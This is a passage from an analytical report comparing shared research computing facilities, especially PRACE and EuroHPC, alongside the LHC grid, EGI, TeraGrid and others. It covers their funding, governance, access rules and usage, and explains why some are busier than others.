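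Joint buyers limit the coordination they need by agreeing on only a few things, but this means giving up some control. They can choose among suppliers and set contract conditions, but they don't decide which chips a supplier buys, who gets priority in a shortage or when it retires a service. OCRE's list also made it easier for European universities to buy from the American companies that Gaia-X's founders wanted to depend on less.

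Buyers have to define independence before they can demand it. The EU's institutions recently did this for their own office and administrative computing, rather than for researchers. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) says that sovereignty was difficult to require in a tender until the Commission had a method for measuring it. It then used the method to award contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four groups of suppliers, about six months after opening the tender. According to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026), the winners include Scaleway, which had walked out of Gaia-X, and a group that uses a joint venture between France's Thales and Google. American technology can therefore still qualify if a European company operates it under strict enough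 rules.

Rented capacity also ends with the contract. When the Helix Nebula pilots closed, the ten buyers kept their test software and what they had learned, but they had no machines. If they had bought machines, they would have had capacity for a few more years, but they would have had to pay for staff and electricity throughout. Renting is the better deal for a short burst of work. A group that needs the same large machine every week for years has more reason to own one, particularly if no supplier will promise to keep it available.

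## EuroHPC: jointly bought supercomputers

European countries have also pooled supercomputers that they own rather than rent. From 2010, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE) let researchers from its member countries apply for time on machines that a few of those countries had bought. Since 2018, an EU body, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), has bought machines with EU and national money. Scientists apply for time on these machines because the time is free and worth far more than the effort of applying. Companies, especially AI developers, have been harder to attract.

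### PRACE and other countries' users

In PRACE's first five years, from 2010 to 2015, France, Germany, Italy and Spain paid for the supercomputers. PRACE puts their contribution at up to €400 million. Every member also paid an annual fee. The EU mostly paid for training, software work and user support. PRACE lists five such projects that started between 2011 and 2019 and received €91 million from the EU. Scientists reviewed the applications for machine time. CORDIS reports that the machines had provided more than 11 billion core-hours by the time the arrangement changed.

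PRACE was a good deal for a physicist in Portugal, whose country had bought none of the machines. It was less attractive to a French or German ministry, because good proposals from abroad left its own scientists less time on machines that its taxpayers had bought. Members of joint projects often expect a fair return, meaning contracts, jobs or machine time in proportion to what they paid, but PRACE did not guarantee the host countries one.

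The hosts' five-year commitments ended in 2015, and the members ratified a new arrangement, PRACE 2, only in March 2017. *PRACE2*, from the Italian supercomputing consortium CINECA, describes the terms. Switzerland had joined as a fifth host, and countries without a host machine could contribute as "General Partners". Only researchers from host or General Partner countries could lead an application, though projects could invite scientists from elsewhere to take part. Reviewers still judged eligible proposals on scientific merit alone.

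A General Partner's contribution therefore bought the right to compete for computing time, not a fixed number of hours, and a small country with a few outstanding groups could win more than it had paid for. Five of the 25 members (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Israel, Luxembourg and Turkey) are missing from the list of contributors in PRACE's *Members*. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Luxembourg later hosted EuroHPC machines, so they were evidently willing to pay for supercomputing when the machine would be in their own country.

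### Votes and money

EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, a body that EU law creates so that the EU and its partners can fund and run a programme together. It can sign contracts and own computers, whereas PRACE depended on what its hosts chose to buy. EuroHPC's members are the EU (represented by the European Commission), 35 countries and three private associations of technology companies and researchers. It is based in Luxembourg and has a mandate until 2033.

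The EU plans to contribute €3.15 billion from 2021 to 2027, the participating countries €2.99 billion and the private members €900 million, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025).

The Commission has half the votes on the governing board. On general matters the countries share the other half equally, but on buying and running supercomputers they vote in proportion to what they have contributed. A country that has contributed a tenth of the national money therefore has 5% of the votes on these decisions. The Commission can block any decision but needs support from some of the countries to pass one. Countries that pay nothing towards the machines have no vote on them, so the hosts avoid repeating the PRACE argument on the board.

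EuroHPC's administrative budget is small, at €92 million, or 1.3% of the planned €7 billion, and the EU pays all of it. This doesn't include the time that ministries and computing centres spend on EuroHPC business, and it may be too low for the work. At the end of 2024, EuroHPC had 40 of its 54 planned staff, and the auditors warned that the vacancies could keep it from carrying out its plans. Its unspent cash had grown to €905 million.

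### Choosing a site and buying the machine

Computing centres compete to host a machine. EuroHPC publishes a call, and a centre applies with its government's backing, often leading a group of countries that promise to share the cost. Outside experts assess the building, power supply, network connection, running costs and the centre's experience, and EuroHPC's board decides. In June 2019 it chose eight sites, three for very large machines (in Finland, Italy and Spain) and five for smaller ones.

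The five smaller machines, in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Luxembourg, Portugal and Slovenia, add little capacity. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024), written for a think tank on catastrophic risks, gives figures showing that the three large machines provide 95% of the total measured speed of all eight. The smaller machines have other benefits, such as trained staff and local support, and they give more countries a visible return on their contributions.

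EuroHPC owns the largest machines and shares ownership of the smaller ones with their hosts. Under the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)8* (2018), a machine can eventually pass to its host, or the owner can sell or scrap it.

For its largest purchases, EuroHPC discusses the specification with several suppliers before they make final offers. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) credits this method with getting better prices and technology than a simple tender would have. EuroHPC also considers how much a bid would benefit European industry. Lenovo, the Chinese computer company, challenged EuroHPC's purchasing in court and lost in October 2022.

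Favouring European suppliers leaves EuroHPC with few to choose from. The auditors highlighted advances that EuroHPC had paid to a supplier with uncertain finances, and put the potential impact at up to €88.4 million. This industrial policy fits the aim of depending less on foreign suppliers, but a user who only wants a fast machine gains little from it.

### How LUMI's time is divided

LUMI stands in a former paper mill in Kajaani, in northern Finland, where the cold climate and cheap hydroelectric power keep running costs down. Finland bought it with the EU and nine other countries: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. The budget for buying and running it was a little over €200 million, which the table rounds to €200 million.

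| Who paid | Contribution | Share of LUMI's time | Who hands out the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | about €100 million | 50% | EuroHPC, through calls open to researchers across Europe |
| Finland | about €50 million | 25% | Finland |
| The nine other countries together | about €50 million | 25% | Each country, for its own share |

Each country's share of the whole machine equals its share of the total cost, so a country that contributed €5 million of about €200 million gets 2.5%. LUMI has nearly 12,000 GPUs, which could supply about 105 million GPU-hours a year. The country would therefore have about 2.6 million GPU-hours a year to give its researchers, equivalent to 300 GPUs running non-stop.

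Joint ownership lets one of the country's teams run a job on 2,400 GPUs at once for about six weeks, which would use up the whole year's share. A small cluster that the country bought for itself with the same €5 million couldn't run a job that large.

LUMI is also cheap per hour if people use it. Over five years, with the GPUs busy 80% of the time, its €200 million cost comes to about €0.48 per GPU-hour, even if the whole cost is assigned to the GPUs and none to the ordinary processors. LUMI's GPUs are older and slower than Nvidia's H100, but if two of them do the work of one H100, the cost is still less than half the October 2026 H100 rental price of $2.74 per hour. However, LUMI's owners paid for most of it before they knew how many people would use it, whereas a commercial renter can stop paying at any time.

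This division largely settles the PRACE dispute. The EU pays for the time that is open to everyone, and each country's contribution buys time for its own researchers. A Finnish scientist can apply to Finland, EuroHPC or both. Switzerland was not among EuroHPC's 35 participating countries in the Commission's 2025 list, but it gets time on LUMI through the group of countries that bought the machine.

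The EU's share of each machine depends on how much it paid, and it paid less towards the smaller ones. The Czech national supercomputing centre, IT4Innovations, reserves 35% of its machine Karolina for EuroHPC's calls (*Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025*).

### Applying for time

EuroHPC has several kinds of access, which IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* arranges by project stage. Benchmark Access gives newcomers a little time to test how well a program runs on a given machine. Development Access is for adapting the program, Regular Access is for research projects, and Extreme Scale Access is for the largest ones. Teams typically use their test results to apply for a larger allocation, so people who have never used a supercomputer have to apply at least twice.

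The waiting time depends on the calendar as well as on the reviewers. EuroCC Greece's *EuroHPC JU announced 2026 call deadlines* lists monthly deadlines for Benchmark and Development Access but only two in 2026 for Regular Access, on 30 March and 4 September. These are 158 days apart. If the next spring deadline falls on the same date, the gap after September is 207 days. A researcher who has an idea on a random day of the year then waits, on average,

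(158² + 207²) / (2 × 365) ≈ 93 days

or about 13 weeks, before the review even starts. At the $1,000 a week assumed in the simple model of the user's choice, the delay *D* is already $13,000. With $4,800 of staff time for the access cost *A*, the free machine is cheaper than renting H100s at $2.74 only for projects of more than about 6,500 GPU-hours. Researchers who plan a year ahead lose much less, because they can finish the proposal just before a deadline and do other work while they wait.

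Most scientists who apply for Regular Access need far more than that. EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025) reports that EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node-hours to about 2,334 projects by December 2025, an average of about 62,000 each. A node is one of the servers that make up a supercomputer, and in a GPU machine it often holds four GPUs. Even if renting a node cost no more than renting a single H100, the average award would be worth $170,000, nearly ten times the cost of applying in the example. The average includes small test projects and a few huge ones, so a typical award may be much smaller.

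The total counts only the hours EuroHPC awarded, so it doesn't show how many hours users requested or used. Node-hours are also a poor way to compare generations of machines. PRACE 2 planned to offer 75 million a year and EuroHPC has awarded fewer than 30 million a year, but a modern GPU node does many times the work of a 2017 node.

Some of this work would be nearly impossible without a machine of this size. Researchers used JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, to simulate the whole Earth system at a horizontal resolution of about one kilometre, tracing energy, water and carbon through the air, sea and land. The team had hardly any alternative to the shared machine for this simulation, which won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling.

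### Companies and AI developers

Companies can apply too, and small ones can use the machines free of charge for innovation projects. The European Commission counts 33 national competence centres, which help local companies and researchers in their own language. In most EU countries, nobody offered this help before EuroHPC. The UK's e-science studies found that researchers often didn't know what national services existed, a problem the centres address.

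Even so, *Industrial HPC Usage in Europe*, by ETP4HPC, one of EuroHPC's private members, predicts that mainly scientists will use the machines. It also predicts unforeseen difficulties for users and operators when industrial users join the scientists.

AI companies showed limited interest at first. Bas and Acelas count 120 AI-related applications between 2021 and September 2023, of which 90 were for small amounts of test or development time. The other 30 were for Regular Access (13) and Extreme Scale Access (17), and only eight of those projects were already running. EuroHPC had no scheme for AI companies until December 2023, when it adopted one allowing AI and data-intensive projects up to 20% of the time on machines with AI chips for a year.

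Bas and Acelas doubted that this would help European companies train the most advanced models. The largest technology companies already had far bigger clusters, and no single company could expect a large enough share of a machine meant to serve many users. The leading European AI companies could also get computing from commercial partners, as Mistral did from Microsoft. This reasoning is about the most advanced models, though, and smaller companies have fewer alternatives. Bas and Acelas also recommended lowering the minimum size of AI projects so that more researchers could work on trustworthy AI.

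A prize competition attracted some of those smaller companies. EuroHPC and the Commission gave four start-ups €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and its Italian counterpart, Leonardo. At the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, the computing would cost $21.9 million. The machines' older chips are worth less than H100s, but the computing was still worth many times the cash.

AI developers also have to get used to batch scheduling. Jobs wait in a queue, as they did on TeraGrid, and the scheduler stops each one at a time limit, often after a day or two. This suits a climate simulation that runs for 20 hours, but a ten-day training run has to save its progress regularly and resume in a new job. If the limit is two days and each of the five jobs waits 12 hours, training takes 12.5 days instead of ten.

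The queue causes more trouble before the main training run than during it. A developer looking for an error may want to run 20 five-minute tests in an afternoon, which is impossible if each one waits an hour. Operators can ease this problem by keeping some nodes free for short tests, though this lowers utilisation. A company that has finished its model needs machines running day and night to serve customers, which a batch queue can't provide. Software is another obstacle on LUMI, which has AMD chips, because developers wrote much of the common AI software for Nvidia chips.

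### What the auditors and the Commission found

By the end of 2024, EuroHPC's private members had contributed €20 million to its first programme, about 5% of the €420 million minimum target. The Commission reported €18.5 million for the end of 2023. For 2021 to 2027, the target more than doubled to €900 million, and the private members had contributed €2.8 million.

These are contributions in kind, mainly the share of research costs that private members bear themselves. The European Court of Auditors blames the financing rules. Private members can't contribute through supercomputer purchases or AI Factories, which make up about 70% of EuroHPC's activities under the current programmes. In the remaining 30%, they can contribute only through innovation grants, which account for 3% of that remainder, or 0.9% of all activities. Since 0.9% of the full €7 billion is about €63 million, the members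 could not reach €900 million under these rules.

The target was therefore missed because of a fault in the rules that the EU and the participating countries agreed, and the miss is weak evidence of whether companies want to use the machines. As a result, €900 million of the planned €7 billion is unlikely to arrive. The auditors have pointed this out repeatedly, but the rules had not changed by the end of 2024.

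By then, the countries had recorded only 5% of their target for 2021 to 2027, compared with 29% for the EU. The countries' figure is too low because it leaves out cash they pay directly to contractors and grant recipients. Under the earlier programme, they also reported costs only when projects ended.

The Commission's 2025 evaluation is much more favourable. It relies on a study by outside consultants, who judged EuroHPC "particularly effective" at building a supercomputing infrastructure and giving researchers, companies and the public sector access to it. The Commission benefits from a favourable evaluation, since it proposed EuroHPC and holds half the votes, but it is easy to verify that the machines exist and that projects are running on them.

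The evidence for EuroHPC's effect on capacity is weaker. The Commission cites the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in which the EU's total computing power grew almost 16-fold between 2017 and 2024. But American computing power there grew nearly 18-fold, from 2.4 times the EU's total to 2.7 times. Much of the EU's growth must have come from faster chips, which any buyer could have bought. The EU's share of the ranking also rose from 12% to 20.8%, partly because China no longer reports all its machines.

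A better argument is that few countries could have bought a machine like LUMI alone. Before EuroHPC, the EU had 27 separate supercomputing programmes, and the Commission estimates that it spent €500 million to €750 million a year less than the United States, China and Japan. Without EuroHPC, national governments might have bought bigger machines, but probably not three that ranked in the world's top ten.

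The Commission also describes delays caused by joint funding. National budgets run on different schedules, and some governments had other priorities or committed their money late. For almost two years, it was unclear whether countries could use the EU's pandemic recovery money for EuroHPC. Research grants took an average of 250.7 days to arrange, which the Commission considers far too long in such a fast-moving field. That figure doesn't include applications for machine time, so users of the supercomputers didn't face this delay. Joint funding affected them mainly by determining when new machines arrived.

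In 2024, Bas and Acelas gave dates of 2024 for JUPITER and 2026 for its French counterpart, now called Alice Recoque. Both are exascale machines, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. Both dates slipped: JUPITER reached full capacity in November 2025, and EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) now gives 2027 for Alice Recoque. A year's delay matters because such a machine will be near the front of the field for only about five years. EuroHPC had three machines in the global top ten in December 2025, but in November 2026 it named only JUPITER, in fifth place.

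### AI Factories, gigafactories and one login

In 2024 the EU changed EuroHPC's rules to let it set up AI Factories, each of which combines a supercomputer suited to AI with data services and staff who help companies and researchers use it. In December 2024, EuroHPC chose the first seven hosts and awarded them about €765 million of EU money. It paid for this partly by cancelling or postponing other purchases. It committed only 22% of that year's budget for infrastructure under the EU's Digital Europe programme.

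By December 2025 there were 19 AI Factories and 13 "antennas", smaller sites that connect users in other places to an AI Factory, and EuroHPC was offering start-ups and small companies free access within a few days. That removes most of the delay in the calculation above and makes access practical for much smaller projects. But the number of AI Factories, like the size of Gaia-X's catalogue, doesn't measure use.

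| Project | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and the smaller supercomputers | Running |
| LISA, an upgrade to Leonardo | Opened in June 2026 and newly listed in the TOP500 |
| AI Factories | Open to users, with some of their new machines still to come |
| Platform linking the machines under one login | Planned for mid-2026 |
| Alice Recoque | Planned for 2027 |
| AI gigafactories | Planned, with bidding opened in July 2026 |

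The linking platform is meant to give users a single way to access all the machines. EuroHPC was still awarding the contract when the Commission completed its evaluation, and in December 2025 it expected to connect the machines by mid-2026. Until EuroHPC reports how many people use the platform, it is safer to treat the platform as a plan. A single login would save some paperwork for people who use several machines, but it would help most HPC users less, because they adapt a program to one machine and stay there, as TeraGrid's users did.

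The gigafactories would be much larger data centres for training advanced AI models. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported the opening of the call on 30 July. Under the plan described in Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, the EU and its member states would provide more than €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026) points out that only about €1 billion of the total is committed and that the chips would still be American. EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026), a notice for an event on 4 November, still refers to "future AI Gigafactories".

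The gigafactory plan needs almost 900 times as much private money as the €22.8 million that EuroHPC's private members had contributed by the end of 2024. That record is a poor guide to what investors will do, though, because the old rules kept private members out of buying machines. Investors could expect to earn money by selling computing capacity, but a gigafactory would have to match Amazon's and Microsoft's prices and service to win customers.

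## What the cases share and where they differ

EuroHPC let both scientists and companies apply for its machines, and at first mainly scientists came. There are similar contrasts across all the cases.

| Case | Founding users | Their outside option | Access cost | Machines belong to | Who pays | Who decides | Measured use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC grid | Four physics collaborations | Almost none | Low for users, as the experiments' staff do most of the work | Each centre | National funders | Funders, sites and experiments, through many boards | Most of the 8 billion CPU-hours on EGI's sites in 2025 |
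| EGI's cloud | Any scientist | University clusters, commercial clouds | Application, then technical set-up | National providers | National providers, EU grants | A council of 28 members | 43 million CPU-hours in 2025 |
| TeraGrid | US scientists with large simulations | A campus machine, for about half | Proposal, then a queue for every job | The sites | US government | Eleven rival sites (nine in 2006) and a weak coordinator | 700 million core-hours in 2009 |
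| UK National Grid Service | UK academics | University clusters | Certificate, then set-up on each machine | Universities and laboratories | UK research funders | Partner institutions | About 80 active users a month in 2010 |
| Gaia-X | Cloud and industrial companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | As for any commercial cloud | Private providers | Customers | Members' committees and a board | No customer figures, 600 labelled services |
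| EOSC EU Node | Any European researcher | Laptop, department server, university cluster | Close to zero | A contractor | EU | European Commission | About 110 active cloud projects a month in 2026 |
| Joint cloud buying | Ten research bodies, then universities in about 40 countries | Own machines, own tender | An order under the contract | Commercial suppliers | Buyers, with EU help | A lead buyer | Two pilots in 2018, later orders and vouchers |
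| PRACE | Scientists with large simulations | A national machine, if any | Proposal and review | Host countries | Host countries | Hosts choose machines, reviewers choose projects | More than 11 billion core-hours |
| EuroHPC | Much the same scientists | A national machine, or rented GPUs for small projects | Proposal and review | EuroHPC and hosts | EU and member countries | Commission and countries, partly by contribution | 145 million node-hours by December 2025 |

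The units in the last column differ too much to rank the facilities, but the LHC grid, TeraGrid, PRACE and EuroHPC were clearly busy, while EGI's cloud, the National Grid Service (NGS) and the EOSC EU Node were quieter. Quiet facilities have five common explanations: the sites' systems don't work together, governance takes too much effort, the users have no common task, the users have something better to use, or the members quarrel over what each gets back. The fourth, that users have something better, fits the table best. A common task also matters, but mainly for federations. Governance and quarrels over returns mostly affect when a facility opens and whether anyone funds the next one.

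### Interoperability

For several years the UK ran two research grids at once, GridPP for particle physicists and the NGS for academics in general. Katz and colleagues report that the NGS chose its interfaces to stay compatible with GridPP and the wider European grid, so incompatible software can't easily explain why GridPP did so much better. GridPP had a large community of users, while the NGS had about 1,200, of whom about 80 ran jobs in a typical month. The NGS supplied about 600 processor-days of computing a day, just over 1% of what the Open Science Grid delivered in the United States.

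The EOSC EU Node has the same problem. A university login gives access to its services, but few people run anything there. The LHC experiments succeeded on grids with partly different software because their own programs hid the differences. Incompatible systems still waste users' time, most of all in small laboratories without programmers. But making systems compatible helps only people who already want to use several sites, and TeraGrid had few of them.

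Historians of infrastructure would expect this. *Report of a Workshop on "History & Theory of Infrastructure"* (Edwards, Jackson and colleagues, 2007) describes a path that railways, electric power, telephones and the Internet all roughly followed. Someone builds a complete local system, as Edison did for electric lighting. Others copy it elsewhere and adapt it, which leaves incompatible versions. Engineers then join these with gateways, such as the rotary converter that connected direct-current and alternating-current power systems. By that stage, each local system has users who gain from the link. The World Weather Watch, an international exchange of weather data, links national weather services that already had forecasts to make and needed one another's observations.

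TeraGrid's founders designed the links between sites before they had users who wanted them. In 2007, Edwards and colleagues still placed TeraGrid and nearly all similar projects at the stage of building local systems, meaning systems within one scientific field.

They also describe a gateway as part technology and part social choice, because people have to agree to use it. Grid developers learned this through the Open Grid Forum, which wrote their standards. *Grid Computing* (Nabrzyski, Kurowski and colleagues, 2012), a report on a workshop in Poland, gives two reasons why the forum's work fell short. Some delegates took part because their projects had promised to, and it wasn't clear that they wanted a result. At times, the people writing a standard were not the ones who would have to make it work.

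Edwards and colleagues estimate that infrastructures usually take 40 to 50 years to grow, and the EU began its first grid project only in 2001. EOSC's defenders could therefore fairly argue that common data formats may need more time to become useful. The argument is weaker for computing power, because commercial clouds attracted large numbers of customers over the same years. A slow start is also poor evidence that a project will eventually succeed, because historians mostly study infrastructures that did.

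### Governance overhead

The LHC grid is heavily governed and heavily used, so overhead alone can't explain why other facilities are little used. Campana, Britton and Boccali, in *The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid input to the ESPP24-26*, describe its management layer as thin. That may be true of its central staff, but funders, sites and experiments also supply people for its many boards.

Much of this governance is checking. Each month, according to WLCG's *Grid Accounting*, the grid's coordinators compile what every site supplied and every experiment used, and ask site administrators to confirm the figures. The group that scrutinises the experiments' requests also checks these records, and CERN (2024) reports that it found the experiments' information accurate. The checks take time, but they let a ministry see what its money paid for. The machines are also full. Dewhurst (2026) describes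 the processors at the UK's main LHC centre as "effectively full" in April 2026.

It matters who does the governance work and when. On the LHC grid, managers and funders do it. In Gaia-X, it fell on engineers at small companies. In EOSC, it came before the EU Node opened, so researchers experienced it as a delay.

The work also grows with the number of members. Suppose every pair of members makes its own agreement. Each of *n* members then has *n* − 1 partners, and each agreement covers two members, so the total is

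*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

The 27 countries of the EU would need 351 agreements if every pair made its own, but only 27 if each country made one with a common hub. A 28th country would have to make 27 new agreements under the pairwise arrangement, but only one with the hub.

EGI is a hub of this kind. Its agreement with the LHC grid (EGI and WLCG) describes a platform through which providers harmonise their interfaces and connect to a common point. Connecting 210 providers pairwise would take 21,945 agreements. Even the largest provider, CERN's centre, benefits from the central services. EGI (2026) reports that its security group helped the centre avoid 49 critical software vulnerabilities in 2025.

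A hub is harder to negotiate than its number of agreements suggests, because all the members have to accept the same terms. For example, if each of 27 governments independently had a 95% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all 27 would accept it would be 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. The difficulty of getting every member to agree helps explain why the LHC grid's members avoid reopening their main memorandum and change its annexes instead. EuroHPC reduces the problem by voting, so one small country can't block a purchase.

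A hub is least useful in disputes over money and priority. Members can all gain from a common login, and one country's use of it takes nothing from another, but an hour of machine time used by a Finnish project is unavailable to a Czech one. Even if a hub publishes who contributed and who benefited, somebody has to accept less when demand exceeds capacity.

The hub also doesn't control its members' budgets and can't make national funders pay. In spring 2026, the University of Bern's computing group cut the storage it pledged to the LHC grid to 500 terabytes. UniBE (2026) attributes the cut to national funding that was "in a total mess". The group had 2.2 petabytes running and didn't intend to retire it, but it announced the smaller pledge to an international board to draw attention to the funding problem. In 2026, 25 years after CERN's Council approved the grid, a WLCG task force was still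 seeking agreement on how to plan and pledge resources.

### A common task

EGI provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Its physicists, who use the high-throughput sites, and its cloud users have the same coordinating body and security policies, and many of the same countries supply both services. Yet in 2024 use of the high-throughput sites grew by 5.7%, according to EGI, while use of the cloud fell by nearly a quarter. Differences in governance or in the number of countries involved therefore can't explain much of the gap between the two services.

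The physicists came as organised groups, with shared data, shared programs and staff to spread jobs across sites, while cloud users mostly come one project at a time. But a particle physicist also needs far more processor time than most scientists do, so the gap in usage would be large even if every cloud user were satisfied with the service. The opposite trends, with the physicists' usage rising and the cloud's falling, are better evidence than the size of the gap, although the end of subsidies explains part of the fall in cloud usage.

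Many researchers don't belong to anything like an LHC experiment. Alex Voss, who studied UK researchers' use of shared computing, told a 2007 workshop that research often consists of individual work and loose, ad hoc collaboration, HPCwire reported. Virtual organisations suit such work badly. At the same workshop, Phil Papadopoulos of the San Diego Supercomputer Center said that grid researchers were rewarded for new ideas and papers rather than for making software easier to use.

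Nabrzyski and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10,000 of the 1.8 million researchers funded by the European Commission, or about 0.6%, used production facilities such as EGI or PRACE. Many of the others may never have needed more than a desktop computer, so the low share doesn't by itself mean the facilities failed. But it suggests how few researchers a facility "for all science" may attract.

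A common task can also come from fields other than physics. Grid'5000 is a French network of clusters on which computer scientists test large distributed systems. Before it opened in 2005, its planners interviewed ten research groups, which described 100 experiments they might run. By about 2010 it had become an everyday tool for French researchers, according to Katz and colleagues. Nabrzyski and colleagues mention a smaller example, an earthquake research project that spent 18 months discussing what its community needed and six months developing the tools. The users' analyses then ran faster.

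TeraGrid, PRACE and EuroHPC attracted heavy use without a common task because researchers in different fields, such as climate modelling and chemistry, came for machines that are hard to find elsewhere. A common task therefore seems to matter most in a federation of ordinary computers, where somebody has to adapt the work to many sites, whereas users of one large machine can each adapt their own program.

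### The outside option

Around 1970, the American defence research agency ARPA wanted its contractors to share computers over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Many didn't want outsiders on their machines. Lawrence Roberts, an ARPA manager quoted by Edwards and colleagues, recalled telling universities that ARPA wouldn't buy them new computers until they had used up the network's resources. ARPA could insist on this because it also paid for the new computers the universities wanted. A multinational consortium seldom has that power, because its members' scientists buy computers with money from many other sources.

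The UK's experience was the opposite. Katz and colleagues report that many of those who logged in to NGS machines directly came from universities that had no high-performance computers of their own, or whose computers were overloaded or charged for. The UK then invested heavily in mid-sized university clusters, and a number of NGS users moved to them. These moves are better evidence than an interview about preferences, because they show what users did when their alternatives improved.

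The outside option also explains differences between users of the same facility. EuroHPC's rules were much the same for a climate scientist and an AI start-up, but the start-up could rent GPUs elsewhere without a queue, while the climate scientist had nowhere else to simulate the whole Earth.

This explanation risks being circular, because if a facility is little used, one can always suppose that people had something better. It is useful only if there is separate evidence about the alternative, such as the new university clusters, the price of a rented GPU or the fact that the LHC's data are on its grid. It also assumes that people compare their options, but some of the UK researchers in Voss's interviews had never heard of the national services.

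### Fair return, and who pays

PRACE and EuroHPC served much the same scientists with the same kind of machine, and both used expert reviewers to choose projects. The argument over fair return affected the owners' willingness to pay, but it did not keep users away, since scientists used both sets of machines heavily. PRACE's members struggled to agree on new terms, while EuroHPC's members plan to contribute far more money.

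The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) offers a general explanation for the hosts' reluctance. Olson argued that self-interested people won't contribute to a good that benefits everyone unless the group is small or something, such as coercion, gives them a reason to. Ostrom, a political scientist who later tested such claims, says this became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

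Suppose each euro spent on a supercomputer produces €3 worth of research. If a host's scientists win a fifth of the machine time in open competition, the host gets back 60 cents' worth for each euro it spends, so it has a reason to let others pay. On LUMI, a country's contribution buys time for its own researchers, so the country gets the full €3 and has more reason to contribute.

DEISA, the supercomputing network that preceded PRACE, differed in that national budgets paid for all its machines. Katz and colleagues list the small share that each country released, about 5%, among its limitations. Reviewers considered national preferences as well as scientific merit.

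PRACE and EuroHPC differed in funding as well as rules. The EU pays about half the cost of LUMI, whereas PRACE's hosts bought their own machines, and a country is more likely to join when someone else matches its spending. The comparison supports the idea that returns matter to governments, but it can't separate the effect of the time shares from that of the EU's contribution.

Contributions to the LHC grid are uneven. EGI (2026) reports that the UK's 17 centres supplied 1.42 billion CPU-hours in 2025, about 90,000 times as many as Croatia's two. The UK and CERN together supplied about 44% of EGI's high-throughput hours. The large contributors still have a reason to continue, because nearly all the hours go to physics, including experiments their own scientists work on.

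The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a small part of a group may gain enough from a shared good to supply it even if nobody else contributes. Others can then benefit while contributing little. For example, physicists would have needed most of the Open Science Grid anyway, and in late 2010 researchers in other fields used about 15% of its 45,000 processor-days a day, or some 6,750. That is 11 times what the UK's whole NGS delivered, though the US has about five times the UK's population.

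Contributors also get rewards that others don't. The Nordic countries run a shared Tier-1 centre for the LHC, and NordForsk's *Nordic WLCG Tier-1 facility Annual report 2025* records that all 185 ALICE papers and 252 ATLAS papers that year acknowledged it. These acknowledgements cost almost nothing and are one of Olson's special devices.

### Conditions for a lasting commons

Ostrom also studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that communities had managed for generations without a state or a private owner in charge. She found eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to share. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates them for shared data, AI models and computers:

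- It is clear who may use the resource and what it includes.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is related to what they put in.
- Most of the people affected can help change the rules.
- Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves.
- Penalties start small and grow with the offence.
- Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments accept the members' right to organise.
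- Large systems have several layers, each managing its own part.

The LHC grid meets most of these conditions. The experiments and sites are represented on its boards, and administrators check its monthly accounts. The Nordic centre is an example of layering, because several countries coordinate their pledges and appear to the rest of the grid as one site. Penalties are weak (lost credit and some embarrassment), but WLCG reports that sites generally exceed their agreed availability targets.

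EuroHPC is further from this model, although Garrido-Merchán counts it among the public initiatives that pool computing capacity. Governments vote on the rules under which researchers apply for access, so most users have no direct say in them.

Ostrom's conditions are about protecting a resource that people already want. They help explain why the LHC grid has lasted, since its members have to share scarce capacity year after year, but not why a facility lacks users. The EOSC EU Node could satisfy all eight conditions and still have too few users, because good rules for dividing computing time don't create a need for it.

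### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to separate five explanations, especially when the favourable conditions occur together. The LHC physicists have a common task, almost no alternative, staff who shield them from the software's faults, and funders who see a direct return. If any one of these had been missing, the grid might have ended up like the NGS. The cases also influenced each other. DEISA's work fed into PRACE, PRACE's quarrel shaped what governments wanted from EuroHPC, and EGI helps run the EOSC EU Node.

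Apart from TeraGrid and the worldwide LHC grid, the main cases are European, and most of them received EU funding. Some problems that look common to all shared computing may therefore result from how the EU funds research. Cases from Asia, Africa or Latin America might lead to different conclusions.

It is also unknown what users would have done without the facility. Operators could learn something about this by comparing the later work of applicants who narrowly missed getting machine time with that of applicants who narrowly succeeded. None of the nine appears to have published such a comparison. Without one, it is unclear whether a busy machine is running research that would otherwise have been impossible or research that would have run elsewhere a month later.

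Most usage figures come from the people who run the facilities. Katz and colleagues based their survey on answers from contributors who knew the systems well, and they list about 1,200 users for the NGS in one passage and about 700 in another. For 2025, EGI reports about 2,600 supported publications a year in its annual report and more than 2,300 in its impact reports. Nabrzyski and colleagues concede that their workshop consisted mostly of infrastructure providers. Edwards and colleagues doubt that candid reports of failure will come easily, given the incentives of those who fund, sponsor and build such systems.

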